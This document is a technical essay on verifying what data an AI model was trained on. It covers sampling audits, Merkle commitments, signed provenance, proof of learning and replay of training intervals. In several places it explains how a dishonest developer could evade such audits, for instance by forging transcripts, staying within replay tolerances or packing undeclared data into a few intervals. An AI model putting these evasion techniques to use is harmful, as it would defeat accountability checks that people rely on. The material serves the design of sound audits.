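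A margin of one percentage point is useless for very small shares, though. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) checked the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text whose makers had replaced email addresses with placeholders. The placeholders appeared in 3.74 percent of the sampled documents, and 0.009 percent still contained a real address. A sample of 18,445 documents would include only one or two with a real address.

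The auditor and the developer also have to agree on the total that a share is measured against. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to measure how much of their text AI had written. Only 58 percent of the archive's 194.9 billion page captures were eligible, because the rest had too little text or none that software could extract. The unit matters too, since a developer could inflate the licensed share of its documents by adding millions of very short licensed ones. If the claim is about tokens, the auditor should pick random positions in the text rather than random documents, as in the Books3 example.

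Recognition errors distort estimates too. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Every day, an AI model labels a random sample of posts. If r is the chance that the model recognises a violation and f the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless post, then:

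```
measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)
```

Suppose a check correctly flags 90 percent of the items it is looking for (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others (f = 0.05). If the true share is 30 percent, the measured share is 30.5 percent, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If the true share is 1 percent, the measured share is 5.85 percent, nearly six times the true share. An auditor who knows r and f can correct for this by subtracting f from the measured share and dividing the result by r − f. When the true share is this low, a small mistake about f causes a large error in the corrected figure. An auditor who believed f was 0.04 would get about 2.2 percent instead of 1.

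Pinterest also uses a sampling method that could help auditors look for rare documents. Its existing safety software gives each post a risk score, and the sampling program picks high-scoring posts more often. Dobi and colleagues then give less weight to posts that were more likely to be picked, which keeps the estimate unbiased. An auditor could do the same with a keyword list, but someone would first have to run the list over the whole corpus. If the developer ran it, the auditor would need a reason to trust the scores.

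### Who chooses the sample, and when?

These figures all assume that the documents the auditor inspects are chosen purely at random. A developer that draws its own sample can pick clean documents and call them random. If the auditor draws the sample, everyone else has to trust that the auditor did not help the developer. The developer also has to commit to its dataset before it learns which documents were selected, because otherwise it can replace them with harmless ones.

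A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule, solves the first problem. The auditor and the developer can both compute the selection from that value. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a beacon that releases 512 random bits every minute. In drand, which Filecoin uses for its storage challenges, independent operators produce each value jointly, so no small group of them can predict or change it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that users can also combine several sources, and the result is random as long as one of them is. *OVIG* (2026) uses a later beacon value to choose which stretches of a training run to replay.

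Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, turned this idea into a complete protocol, which they call NoCherry because it is meant to prevent cherry-picking. Their main example is a private collection of test questions for AI models, but they also mention training data. Applied to a developer's dataset, it works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each document, combines the result with a secret random number and hashes it again. It puts these hashes in a list, adds the share of documents it will reveal and the number of the current drand round, and signs the whole thing.
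2. It sends the signed list to several independent servers. Each server notes the time and accepts the list only if the value that will decide the selection, two rounds later, is not yet out.
3. When that value appears, each server uses it and the list to compute which documents the developer must reveal. It then returns a signed receipt.
4. The developer reveals the selected documents and their random numbers. The auditor checks the signatures, recomputes the selection and compares each document with its hash. A missing document counts as a failure.

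The servers never receive the documents. At least one of the servers the auditor relies on must report the time honestly, because a dishonest server could accept a list after the draw and backdate it. Fixing the round in the signed list also keeps the servers in agreement. In tests without this rule, servers that received the same list up to three seconds apart often used different rounds, and almost always selected different documents as a result. With the rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the right round.

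A dishonest developer could still register many versions of the same dataset, each with different random numbers, and show the auditor only the one whose sample contained the fewest forbidden documents. If 1 percent of the documents were forbidden, a single random sample of 460 documents would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. But if the developer secretly tried 100 versions, it would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one clean sample.

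NoCherry therefore has the auditor fix a name for the audit in advance and choose the servers whose receipts it will require. An honest server registers only one list under each name. After the draw, the auditor asks all the servers what they registered, so the developer can't abandon a bad draw by pretending a server failed. However, a real server failure can make an honest developer fail the audit. The rule also doesn't cover lists registered under other names or by other identities, so someone has to make sure each developer has only one identity.

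Repeated attempts also weaken deterrence. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if an audit catches a cheating developer 10 percent of the time, a penalty of at least nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the developer can make five hidden attempts, the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

The protocol is fast for small datasets. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds, and checking a receipt took 0.12 to 0.24 seconds, depending on the selection method. Hashing ran at 400 mebibytes per second. At that rate, one such laptop would take about 26 hours to hash the example corpus, but a developer could easily split the work among many machines.

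The list of hashes is a bigger obstacle. At 67 bytes per item, the list for the example corpus would be 670 gigabytes, and the developer would have between two and five seconds to send it to every server. A Merkle root would reduce this to 32 bytes, but each revealed document would then need a 1.1-kilobyte inclusion proof. Karamuk and colleagues list a Merkle version as future work. They tested the protocol with servers on a local network and had not yet deployed the current version.

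Each audit also reveals the sampled documents to the auditor. A developer might not mind showing 460 of them, but 4.6 million would reveal a lot about a dataset it considers a trade secret, and repeated audits would reveal more. Even a large sample is drawn only from the developer's list of documents, so it can't include a folder of pirated books that the developer left off the list.

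## What does a developer's commitment to a dataset prove?

In a storage audit, an honest client prepares the file, and the server can cheat only by deleting or damaging it afterwards. A developer making a claim about training data, by contrast, is willing to keep the dataset it shows to auditors, since 40 terabytes fit on a handful of hard disks. It gains by omitting documents or labelling them falsely before anyone else sees the dataset.

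| | Stored file | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the data? | The client, who wants it kept | The developer, whose claim is in doubt |
| Who makes the tags or the tree? | The client, or a provider whose root the client checks | The developer |
| How does the audited party gain by cheating? | It deletes data or hides a loss | It omits data or mislabels it |
| What does the other side want to know? | Whether the file survives | Which data produced the weights |

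The security definition for provable data possession (PDP) makes no assumptions about what is in the file. Ateniese and colleagues define security through a game in which an attacker chooses every block of the file and an honest party tags the blocks with a secret key. The attacker wins if it can pass a challenge without having all the blocks that the challenge covers. It may fill the file with zeros, because the guarantee concerns only whether it keeps what the honest party tagged. A developer that tags its own dataset is both the attacker and the honest party.

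### Why possession does not show use

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a complete copy of the example corpus, with the same tags, random numbers and keys, and have published the same Merkle root. Alder trained its model on the corpus. Birch trained its model on pirated books but claims to have used the corpus. An auditor runs the same storage audit on both.

1. In a storage audit, the audited party computes its answers from the file, the tags or tree built from the file, the keys and the auditor's challenge. These are the only inputs in Ateniese and colleagues' definition of PDP. The model's weights are not among them.
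2. Alder and Birch have the same inputs, so they can give the same answer to any challenge.
3. The auditor decides on the basis of these answers, so Birch is exactly as likely to pass as Alder.
4. An audit that established use would have to pass Alder and fail Birch. No storage audit can do this.

A larger sample would not help, because Birch would pass as often as Alder whether the audit covered 460 documents or all 10 billion. Stronger cryptography would not help either, because Birch does not need to forge anything. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their proposal for committing to training data. They write that proofs about a committed dataset become meaningful only when the auditor can be sure that the developer computed the commitment correctly from the data it actually used.

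To tell the two companies apart, the auditor needs evidence that depends on the weights or the training run, such as a replay of part of the training. Someone might object that response times or access logs already provide this evidence.

Some storage audits use deadlines. Juels and Kaliski note that a POR can show that a client could retrieve a file within a certain time, which would expose an archive that had moved the file to slower storage. *Proof of Replication*, a paper on the sealed copies used in Filecoin, describes schemes that reject late answers because the provider had enough time to forge them. These deadlines distinguish a company that has the data at hand from one that must fetch or reconstruct it. Birch has the corpus on disks as fast as Alder's, so it answers just as quickly.

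An access log can show that a document was read, which training requires, but not that the document was used for training. If Birch keeps the log, it can falsify the entries. Even if an independent hosting company keeps an honest log, Birch can read the whole corpus in about 11 hours and discard it. It could also spread the requests over three months, in random order, to make them look like a real training run. A log with no reads would be better evidence that the documents weren't used in training, but only if Birch had no other copy.

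### Dates, changes and contents

If a developer publishes a Merkle root in a public log on 1 March and opens a document in June, the inclusion proof shows that the document was in the dataset by 1 March and has not changed since.

The root alone proves little, because any 32 random bytes look like a root. The auditor learns about the contents only when the developer opens documents. If the developer can open 460 randomly chosen positions, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that the developer could open at least 99 percent of all positions. The commitment's date shows only the latest time the dataset could have been assembled. If training began in January, the developer could have assembled a respectable dataset in February and committed to that instead.

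A commitment is still useful. If a novelist sues in June, the developer can't quietly remove the novel from the dataset it committed to in March. If an employee later leaks the real list of training files, investigators can compare it with the committed dataset, and the developer can't say its public claim referred to a different version.

### Proving that a document is absent

An inclusion proof shows that a document is in the tree. To prove that one is missing, the developer could open all 10 billion documents, but a sorted tree offers a much cheaper way. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023), a blog post on the method and its weaknesses, uses a set of eight numbers as an example:

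```
2   3   6   7   9   11   13   14
```

To prove that 8 is absent, the developer gives inclusion proofs for 7 and 9, which also show that 7 is fourth in the sorted list and 9 is fifth. Nothing can lie between two neighbours in a sorted list, so 8 is not in the set. A developer could sort documents the same way by treating their hashes as numbers. For a tree with 34 levels, the two proofs need 33 to 66 hashes in total, or at most about 2.1 kilobytes.

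This works only if the tree really is sorted. A dishonest developer could arrange the leaves like this:

```
2   3   6   7   9   11   13   8
```

The developer can now show one person that 7 and 9 are neighbours, which seems to prove that 8 is absent, and show someone else a valid inclusion proof for 8. Neither person sees enough of the tree to notice the contradiction. According to the blog post, sorted trees are safe when an honest client sorts and hashes its own data before handing it to a server, or when many independent computers calculate the same root and vote on it. A developer that builds its own tree offers neither protection.

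The problem is old. In 1998, Paul Kocher proposed a similar tree for listing security certificates that were no longer valid. In *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management*, Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa later described a method that makes it infeasible for the authority that runs the list to issue contradictory statements about a certificate.

One remedy is to record the smallest and largest values below each node of the tree and include both in the hashes. In the example, the right half of the dishonest tree contains 9, 11, 13 and 8. If the developer records its range truthfully as 8 to 13, anyone who checks the proof about 7 and 9 can see that something smaller than 9 lies in that half. If the developer records 9 to 13 instead, the inclusion proof for 8 fails because 8 is outside the recorded range.

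The blog post recommends a Merkle trie, a tree in which each item's hash determines its place. Starting from the root, each 0 in the hash leads left and each 1 leads right. Each document has only one possible place, so the developer can prove that a document is absent by showing that its place is empty. The developer can't also prove that the document is present, because the same root hash would have to match both an empty place and an occupied one.

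However, if anyone can work out a document's place, outsiders can learn about the dataset by guessing. The random numbers that hide documents in an ordinary Merkle tree don't help here. If they influenced a document's place, an auditor who did not know them could not tell where to look. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this with a verifiable random function, which computes an unpredictable value from a document and a secret key, along with a proof that the value is correct. An illustrator's query would work as follows:

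1. The illustrator sends the developer a drawing.
2. The developer uses its secret key to compute the drawing's place in the tree, and proves that this is the right place.
3. It then proves that the place is occupied by this drawing or that the drawing is absent. The illustrator learns essentially nothing about the rest of the dataset.

In tests, building a tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to produce or check. At the same rate, a tree for the example corpus would take about 2.7 hours to build. That tree would not fit in the test machine's memory, but Meiklejohn and colleagues think the method could handle tens of billions of items with disk storage.

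### Near-copies

A hash changes completely if one letter changes, so an exclusion proof covers only exact copies. Even an honest developer's text will often differ from the original, because the software that prepares training data removes page numbers and menus, repairs hyphenated words and splits long texts. In the example corpus, a 500-kilobyte novel would become about 125 documents. The developer could truthfully prove that the publisher's file is absent even though every sentence of the novel is in the corpus.

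The developer could convert all text to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and hash every run of 50 consecutive words instead of every document. The publisher could then ask about any passage, wherever the developer had split the text. A 4-kilobyte document contains roughly 670 words, or about 620 runs. The example corpus would need about 6.2 trillion hashes, taking up about 200 terabytes, five times as much as the corpus itself. The auditor would also have to check that the developer hashed every run, and if only a few books were left out, a random sample would probably miss them.

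A developer can easily evade even this. If they replace every fiftieth word, no run of 50 words survives intact, and a translation or paraphrase leaves hardly any. But paraphrased instructions for making a nerve agent are as dangerous as the original, and publishing a translation of a novel usually requires the author's permission. Finding such copies requires software that compares the meaning of texts, and it makes the same kinds of mistakes that limit spot checks. Someone also has to run it over the whole corpus, which the developer may not allow.

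### Labels and synthetic text

A developer can store a source and a licence with each document and include them in the document's hash. This prevents the developer from changing the labels later, but it doesn't prove that they are true. For example, a developer that had committed to Books3 with the MIT licence attached would be able to produce valid proofs for every document, even though the licence was false.

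Filecoin had a similar problem. The network rewards companies for storing useful data, but a company can act as its own customer and fill its disks with junk. According to Filecoin's *Verified Clients*, "it is impossible to tell useful data apart from encrypted zeros". Filecoin's 2021 post about its Filecoin Plus programme also reported that it had no reliable algorithm for distinguishing real data from generated randomness. The network therefore relies on people to vet customers. Approved customers receive an allowance called DataCap, and data stored under it counts for more. The programme was still active at the end of 2025, when Filecoin Foundation's *Incentivizing Useful Data Storage on Filecoin* listed a monthly update for December.

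An auditor who can read the sampled documents will notice if they are all zeros, but can rarely tell from the text whether a person or an AI model wrote it. A developer could have a model rewrite pirated books and label the results as its own synthetic text. If the developer also had to record the model, prompt and random seed used for each text, an auditor could try to regenerate a sample, and the prompts might reveal the books. But small differences in how chips round numbers can change a model's output, so an honest developer might fail an exact comparison.

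Exclusivity also remains unproved, because a commitment provides no information about data outside the committed dataset. That requires other methods.

### Tags from the data's owner

Some of these gaps can be closed if someone other than the developer prepares part of the data. Suppose a news agency digitally signs each article together with its licence terms before delivering it. The developer can't alter the article or the terms without invalidating the signature. An auditor who samples the committed dataset can then check the source and licence of each signed article automatically. If the developer claims that 30 percent of its documents are licensed, the auditor can estimate the actual share from the sample of 18,445 documents without depending on anyone's reading of them.

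The agency could also add PDP tags and keep the secret key. This restores the storage model's assumption of an honest client, so a short exchange can show that the developer still has the articles the agency supplied. It doesn't show that the developer trained on them, so Alder and Birch could both pass.

Signatures help only when owners cooperate. Writers whose books are in Books3 never signed anything for the developer, and an unsigned document may still be legal. A developer could set up a shell company to sign pirated books, so the auditor needs a list of trustworthy signers, much as Filecoin needs people to vet its customers. Cleaning an article also invalidates its signature, so the developer would have to keep the signed original and let the auditor repeat the cleaning on a sample.

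### Signed provenance records

A developer can also sign a record of how it produced a model, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes. The record would contain the names, versions and hashes of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, and the training code, software, settings, type of chip, and start and end times. The developer would write it in the format of in-toto, a system for signed statements about how someone produced a piece of software, and sign it with Sigstore. The record would also include the hash of the finished model, so nobody could attach it to a different one.

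With Sigstore, developers don't have to protect a signing key for years. A developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that links its identity to a temporary key and is typically valid for about ten minutes. The developer signs the hash of its file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-405B, whose files total about 2.3 terabytes. Hashing took 32 minutes and signing took 0.6 seconds.

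The signature shows who made the statement, roughly when, and which model it concerns, but not whether the statement is true. Birch could sign a record that falsely names the example corpus, and the signature would still be valid. But a signed lie can be strong evidence in court, which gives developers a reason to be careful.

Public logs work well for website certificates because a website's owner knows which certificates it requested and can spot one it did not. Hardly anyone outside a developer can spot a false training record this way. A publisher could if the record named it as a source of licensed text and it had never sold the developer a licence. But nobody outside the developer would notice if the record left out a dataset.

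Tan and colleagues do not assume that signed records will be available or reliable. In their design, a company checks each model before using it, then allows it, blocks it, or quarantines it if the evidence is insufficient. They have not yet published test results. Developers may also be slow to adopt signing. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that developers had used an earlier signing feature for fewer than 2 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing website.

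### Arc

Arc, a system that Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, addresses a different weakness. Suppose several banks train a model together on their customers' records. A year later, a customer complains about a decision, and an auditor wants to examine the data behind it. A bank could hand over altered records. Arc prevents this by tying the data, the model and the model's answers together in a short receipt:

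1. Each bank commits to its data. The computers that will train the model check that the data they receive matches the commitments.
2. The computers train the model. They commit to the result and to the random choices made during training, so that nobody can manipulate the order of the data.
3. Each bank checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs the list.
4. When a customer uses the model, Arc adds commitments to the customer's input and the model's answer.
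5. In a later audit, the banks supply their data again. If it doesn't match the receipt, the audit stops and identifies the bank responsible.

The computers can do all this without seeing the data, by using secure multi-party computation, in which each computer works on pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Checking an ordinary hash in this way is very slow, so Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. For the numbers 3, 1 and 4, the polynomial is:

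```
g(B) = 3 × B + 1 × B² + 4 × B³
```

The bank commits to this polynomial. In the audit, the computers pick a random value for B, say 2, and calculate the result from the data the bank has just supplied. The bank must then prove that the committed polynomial gives the same result, which is 6 + 4 + 32 = 42. If the bank had changed the 1 to a 2 in the supplied data, the computers would get 46. Two different polynomials can agree at a few values of B, but Arc chooses B from a range so large that this almost never happens. The bank also adds a random number to both sides so that the result reveals nothing about its data. Lycklama and colleagues report that their method is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, and that its commitments are up to a million times smaller.

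Much of Arc's strength comes from separate participants checking one another, but a typical developer of a large model assembles the data, runs the computers and owns the result. Arc's security analysis covers this case and allows such a developer to present any dataset and model it likes, provided that training on that dataset produces that model. Arc therefore requires a separate proof of training when a developer trains without multi-party computation. Lycklama and colleagues considered proof of learning for this purpose but found it less attractive because the auditor needs the original data and has to repeat a lot of the training.

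## Can re-running parts of the training tie the data to the model?

Unlike the result of a storage audit, the result of a replay depends on the model's weights, so it can help distinguish Alder, which trained on the example corpus, from Birch, which only keeps a copy of it. The auditor loads a checkpoint, trains it on the documents that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If Birch used pirated books at that point, training on documents from the corpus will produce weights that don't match that next checkpoint.

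### Committing to a whole training run

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, combined replay with a Merkle tree. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, wanted to stop developers from training on one dataset and claiming to have used another. The developer builds a tree that contains:

- the design of the model and its initial weights;
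- the training algorithm, its settings and its random seeds;
- a numbered list of the hashes of all training documents;
- the numbers of the documents used at each step, in order;
- regular checkpoints, each with the number of steps taken so far.

The developer then signs the root. An auditor who wants certainty has to repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. It takes less compute to check a few intervals, meaning the steps between one checkpoint and the next. For each interval, the developer hands over the two checkpoints and the documents used between them. The auditor checks these against the root and re-runs only those steps. The developer must not know in advance which intervals the auditor will pick.

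Like any spot check, replaying only some of the intervals can miss the falsified ones. In Berghoff's example, the developer has falsified five of a run's 2,500 intervals, and an auditor who replays 50 has about a 90 percent chance of missing all five.

A developer can also lie about the number of steps. It could record 1,000 steps between two checkpoints when it took 5,000, and use the extra 4,000 to train on undeclared data. Berghoff suggests that auditors prioritise intervals where the weights changed unusually much. But a developer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several intervals, so the only reliable way to check the number of steps in an interval is to replay it.

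The scheme also assumes that training with the same initial weights, data and settings always produces exactly the same final weights, but in practice it usually doesn't.

### Why a repeated run gives different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

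GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, split long sums among thousands of small processing units. The order in which they add the parts differs between types of GPU, and sometimes between two runs on the same GPU. Each training step involves a vast number of these sums and starts from the result of the previous step, so small differences in the results can grow.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), using four small models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights. They recorded each training run and replayed its individual steps ten times. With ordinary four-byte numbers on the same hardware, the distance between the replayed and recorded weights was never more than about one millionth. With bfloat16, a two-byte format widely used to train language models, the distance could be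 up to a thousand times larger.

The differences disappeared when the run was replayed on the same type of GPU with the software's automatic speed tuning turned off. They remained when the replay used a different type of GPU, so an auditor whose hardware differs from the developer's has to accept small mismatches.

### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that allows for such mismatches. During training, the developer keeps a transcript containing checkpoints, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The developer encrypts the transcript so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and timestamps it. The training data can stay with the developer until the auditor asks for it.

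The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor checks the initial weights. They must look as if they came from the random distribution that the developer names, or they must belong to an earlier model with its own proof of learning.
2. For each epoch, or full pass through the dataset, the auditor measures how far the weights moved in each interval and picks the intervals with the largest moves.
3. The developer supplies the examples used in those intervals. The auditor checks their hashes and re-runs the steps.
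4. The auditor accepts an interval if the distance between the replayed and recorded weights is below a fixed tolerance.

The check of the initial weights is quite sensitive. Jia and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare these weights with the declared distribution. On average, the test could detect training after seven steps in one model and after a single step in another.

The auditor checks the largest steps to catch people who splice two transcripts together. Someone who has stolen a finished model could briefly train a new one, replace its weights with the stolen ones and continue training from there. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the replacement changed the weights much more than any genuine step did, so an auditor who checked only the largest step in each epoch would have found it. An auditor who checked the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in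 390 chance of finding it.

To find out how much tolerance an auditor needs, they trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on two standard collections of 50,000 training images. Each run had 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. They divided the replay error by the distance between two models trained independently, so an error of 1 means that the replayed model is as far from the original as an unrelated one. ResNet-20 gave these results:

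| What they replayed | Error |
|---|---|
| A single step | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 |

After 78,000 steps, the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one, even with the same initial weights and batches. The settings that reduce randomness slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and did not help ResNet-50. The auditor therefore has to start each replay from a recorded checkpoint, so that the error has little time to grow. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch was enough to keep the error well below 1, and many developers already save them that often.

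Replay isn't exact, so the auditor can't just compare hashes. This is why Jia and colleagues did not use a Merkle tree for the weights. A developer can still use a Merkle tree to commit to its recorded checkpoints, but the auditor needs the checkpoints themselves to compare the weights numerically.

The auditor also sees a lot of training data. If the developer trains for 200 epochs of 390 steps, an auditor who replays just one step per epoch will see about 40 percent of the dataset, because the batches differ from epoch to epoch. If the developer goes through its data only once, an auditor who replays a given share of the run sees the same share of the data. For the example corpus, replaying 1 percent of the run would reveal about 100 million documents.

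### Proving work and proving data

Jia and colleagues designed proof of learning to show that someone had done the work of training a model. The proof could settle a dispute over who owns a model, or show that a hired company had done the training it was paid for. They therefore call a false transcript dishonest only if it takes less computation to produce than honest training. This definition makes sense for theft, since a thief who has to do as much computation as a full training run gains little by stealing the model.

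A developer that wants to hide its training data has already paid for the real run, and it might pay for a second if a false transcript could save it from an expensive lawsuit. It also has every real checkpoint and random seed, whereas the thief Jia and colleagues considered knows the final weights and the dataset but not the random choices made during training. A scheme that makes cheating as expensive as training might therefore stop the thief but not the developer.

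Researchers later found ways to produce false transcripts with less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack of this kind that worked only under settings the auditor could easily change. The paper's own false transcripts passed under many settings and took a fraction of the computation that the earlier attack needed. Other researchers developed data forging, in which a developer replaces examples in a real transcript with others that have nearly the same effect on the weights, so that it can deny having used the originals.

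Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can currently prove a scheme of this kind secure, for three reasons:

- Nobody has an exact description of the noise in training, so an auditor can't calculate the smallest tolerance that honest developers would still pass. Any unnecessary tolerance gives a cheat room to manoeuvre.
- Nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps whose correctness guarantees that all the others are correct.
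- Nobody has shown that a cheat who knows the final weights can't construct a valid transcript more cheaply than by training.

These are open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. Fang and colleagues see commitments as a promising direction, and expect committing to the dataset to need particular care.

A scheme without a security proof may still catch the attacks people know how to carry out. Suliman and colleagues tested this for data forging by replacing every example in a batch. With four-byte numbers, the resulting error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest replay. With bfloat16, it was about 100 times as large. An auditor who had carefully measured the honest error would easily have noticed the difference.

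Replacing a single example was harder to detect because the rest of the batch masked its effect. With bfloat16 and batches of 100 examples, the error was sometimes no larger than in an honest replay. However, the results varied a lot during training, and a developer that trains for more than one epoch has to hide the example each time it recurs. The largest model tested had fewer than 6 million weights, so it is also unclear how well the results apply to large language models.

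Setting the tolerance is itself difficult. In one example, an auditor measures the honest error on an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU and sets the tolerance accordingly. The error for an honest developer that used a Tesla V100 could be 100 times higher, so the auditor would wrongly reject that developer's transcript. A tolerance wide enough for every type of hardware would make cheating easier.

An auditor who can demand an exact match avoids this problem. Suliman and colleagues suspect that it may be infeasible, even for very simple models, to find a different valid batch that changes the weights in exactly the same way.

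### Making training exactly repeatable

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) replayed training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU. In their method, the developer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results and shares some of its rounding decisions with the auditor. Their largest model was GPT-2, with 117 million weights.

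*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights. An auditor can repeat any step of its initial training and get the same result down to the last bit, whether on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. Standard software can at best repeat a calculation exactly on the same machine, so Donaghy and colleagues rewrote the basic operations to make every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, which made them slower. They also fixed the order of the training documents so that it doesn't depend on how many chips the developer uses.

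The dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public, so that many volunteers can check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. Checking every step would remove the uncertainty of sampling, but volunteers can do this only because the dataset is public. A developer that treats its data as a trade secret can't invite the public to replay its training. A developer also has to adopt such software before it starts training, so the method can't help with existing models that were trained without it.

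### Replaying random intervals

Two systems from 2026 combine commitments with replay of randomly chosen training intervals. Both are for customers who hire a company to fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset).

In *OVIG*, the customer fixes the initial model, the dataset, the order of the data and the settings, and publishes them before training. The hired company saves the state of the training run at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states with a Merkle root. After this commitment, a random draw selects the intervals that a committee of auditors will replay.

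The committee compares gradients instead of comparing the weights directly. A gradient is the list of adjustments that a training step would make to the weights. The committee calculates it once from its own replayed state and once from the company's recorded state, then checks the differences against limits based on earlier honest replays on ten types of GPU. It looks at how the differences are spread across all the weights, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few of them.

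The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Limits based on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. When the testers tripled the limits as a safety margin and applied them to a different dataset, up to 1.1 percent of honest steps were still wrongly rejected. With the same margin, the system caught every deviation they tried in the intervals it replayed, including a change to a single token of the input text.

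They also simulated a company that knew the limits and manipulated its training as much as it could within them to change the model's answers to particular inputs. With intervals of 2,000 steps on the language model Qwen3-4B, the manipulation always worked against a check based on the distance between weights, as in proof of learning, but never against the check based on gradients.

In an estimate for a run of one million steps, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the stored data from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. Replaying 5 percent of the intervals between saved states then added 14.3 percent to the computation. But a company that cheats in only one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping such an audit. To deter this, *OVIG* relies on a deposit that the company loses if it is caught. The system therefore assumes that the company responds to financial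 incentives. It also assumes that most committee members are honest and that the company is allowed to show them the data.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that requires an exact match. The company commits to a record of every step, including the hash of the batch, the reported prediction error and the size of the change to the weights. It also saves a full checkpoint every few steps. After the company seals these records, the auditor draws steps at random, with a preference for those that look unusual, and replays each from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

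The reported figures only help the auditor decide where to look, since the company could have made them up. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciCheck* on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They fabricated runs by copying statistics from genuine training. None of their statistical detectors could distinguish these runs from honest ones, but replay exposed them.

Xia and colleagues planted three false entries in the record of a 100-step training run on a model with 7 billion weights. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The entry for that step wrongly stated that the weights had not changed. Training had taken about six minutes, and the audit took under two and a half minutes.

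Xia and colleagues tested on a smaller model whether looking for unusual steps saves the auditor time. They chose the sample sizes using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. If the company had secretly quadrupled the learning rate in some steps, the auditor needed 49 or 67 percent less time than with a purely random sample, depending on the number of altered steps. If the company had skipped some updates, the auditor needed 38 percent more time, because those steps didn't look unusual. Steps in which a developer had swapped licensed novels for similar pirated ones probably wouldn't look unusual either.

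In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the original run exactly. This required the same type of chip and the same software. Repeatable training and record-keeping together made the 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50 percent slower to train, depending on the length of the training texts.

The prototype checks that a batch matches the hash in the company's record, but not that its documents belong to the dataset the customer committed to. The full design includes that check, and an audit of training data would need it. Without it, a company could train on pirated books, record their hashes truthfully and pass every replay.

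### What would replay reveal about Birch?

In both systems, the customer chooses the data, much as the client prepares the file in a storage audit. Birch chose its own data, but it would still find replay much harder to cheat than a storage audit. It trained its weights on pirated books, so to claim that it trained on the example corpus, it needs a transcript in which training on corpus documents produces those weights. If it lists corpus documents next to its real checkpoints, almost any interval the auditor replays will fail.

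Suppose Birch instead trains mostly on the corpus but secretly adds Books3. The run takes 500,000 steps, each using about 80 megabytes of text, and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides it into 500 intervals. The 98 gigabytes of books would fill about 1,230 steps. If Birch spreads the books evenly over the run, every interval contains some of them, and an exact replay of any one interval will expose the fraud. If Birch packs them into two intervals, an auditor who replays 25 intervals has only about a 10 percent chance of picking either. To raise this to 99 percent, the auditor would have to replay about 450 intervals, which would take nearly as much computation as training the model again.

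Inclusion claims are easier to check. A developer that wants to prove it used a publisher's article can point to the step where it did so, and the auditor can replay that interval. The replayed weights have to match the developer's exactly, or at least very closely, because each step in this example uses about 20,000 documents and leaving one out would hardly change the weights. The auditor also has to replay some other intervals, because the developer could have run this one separately from the training of the model it released.

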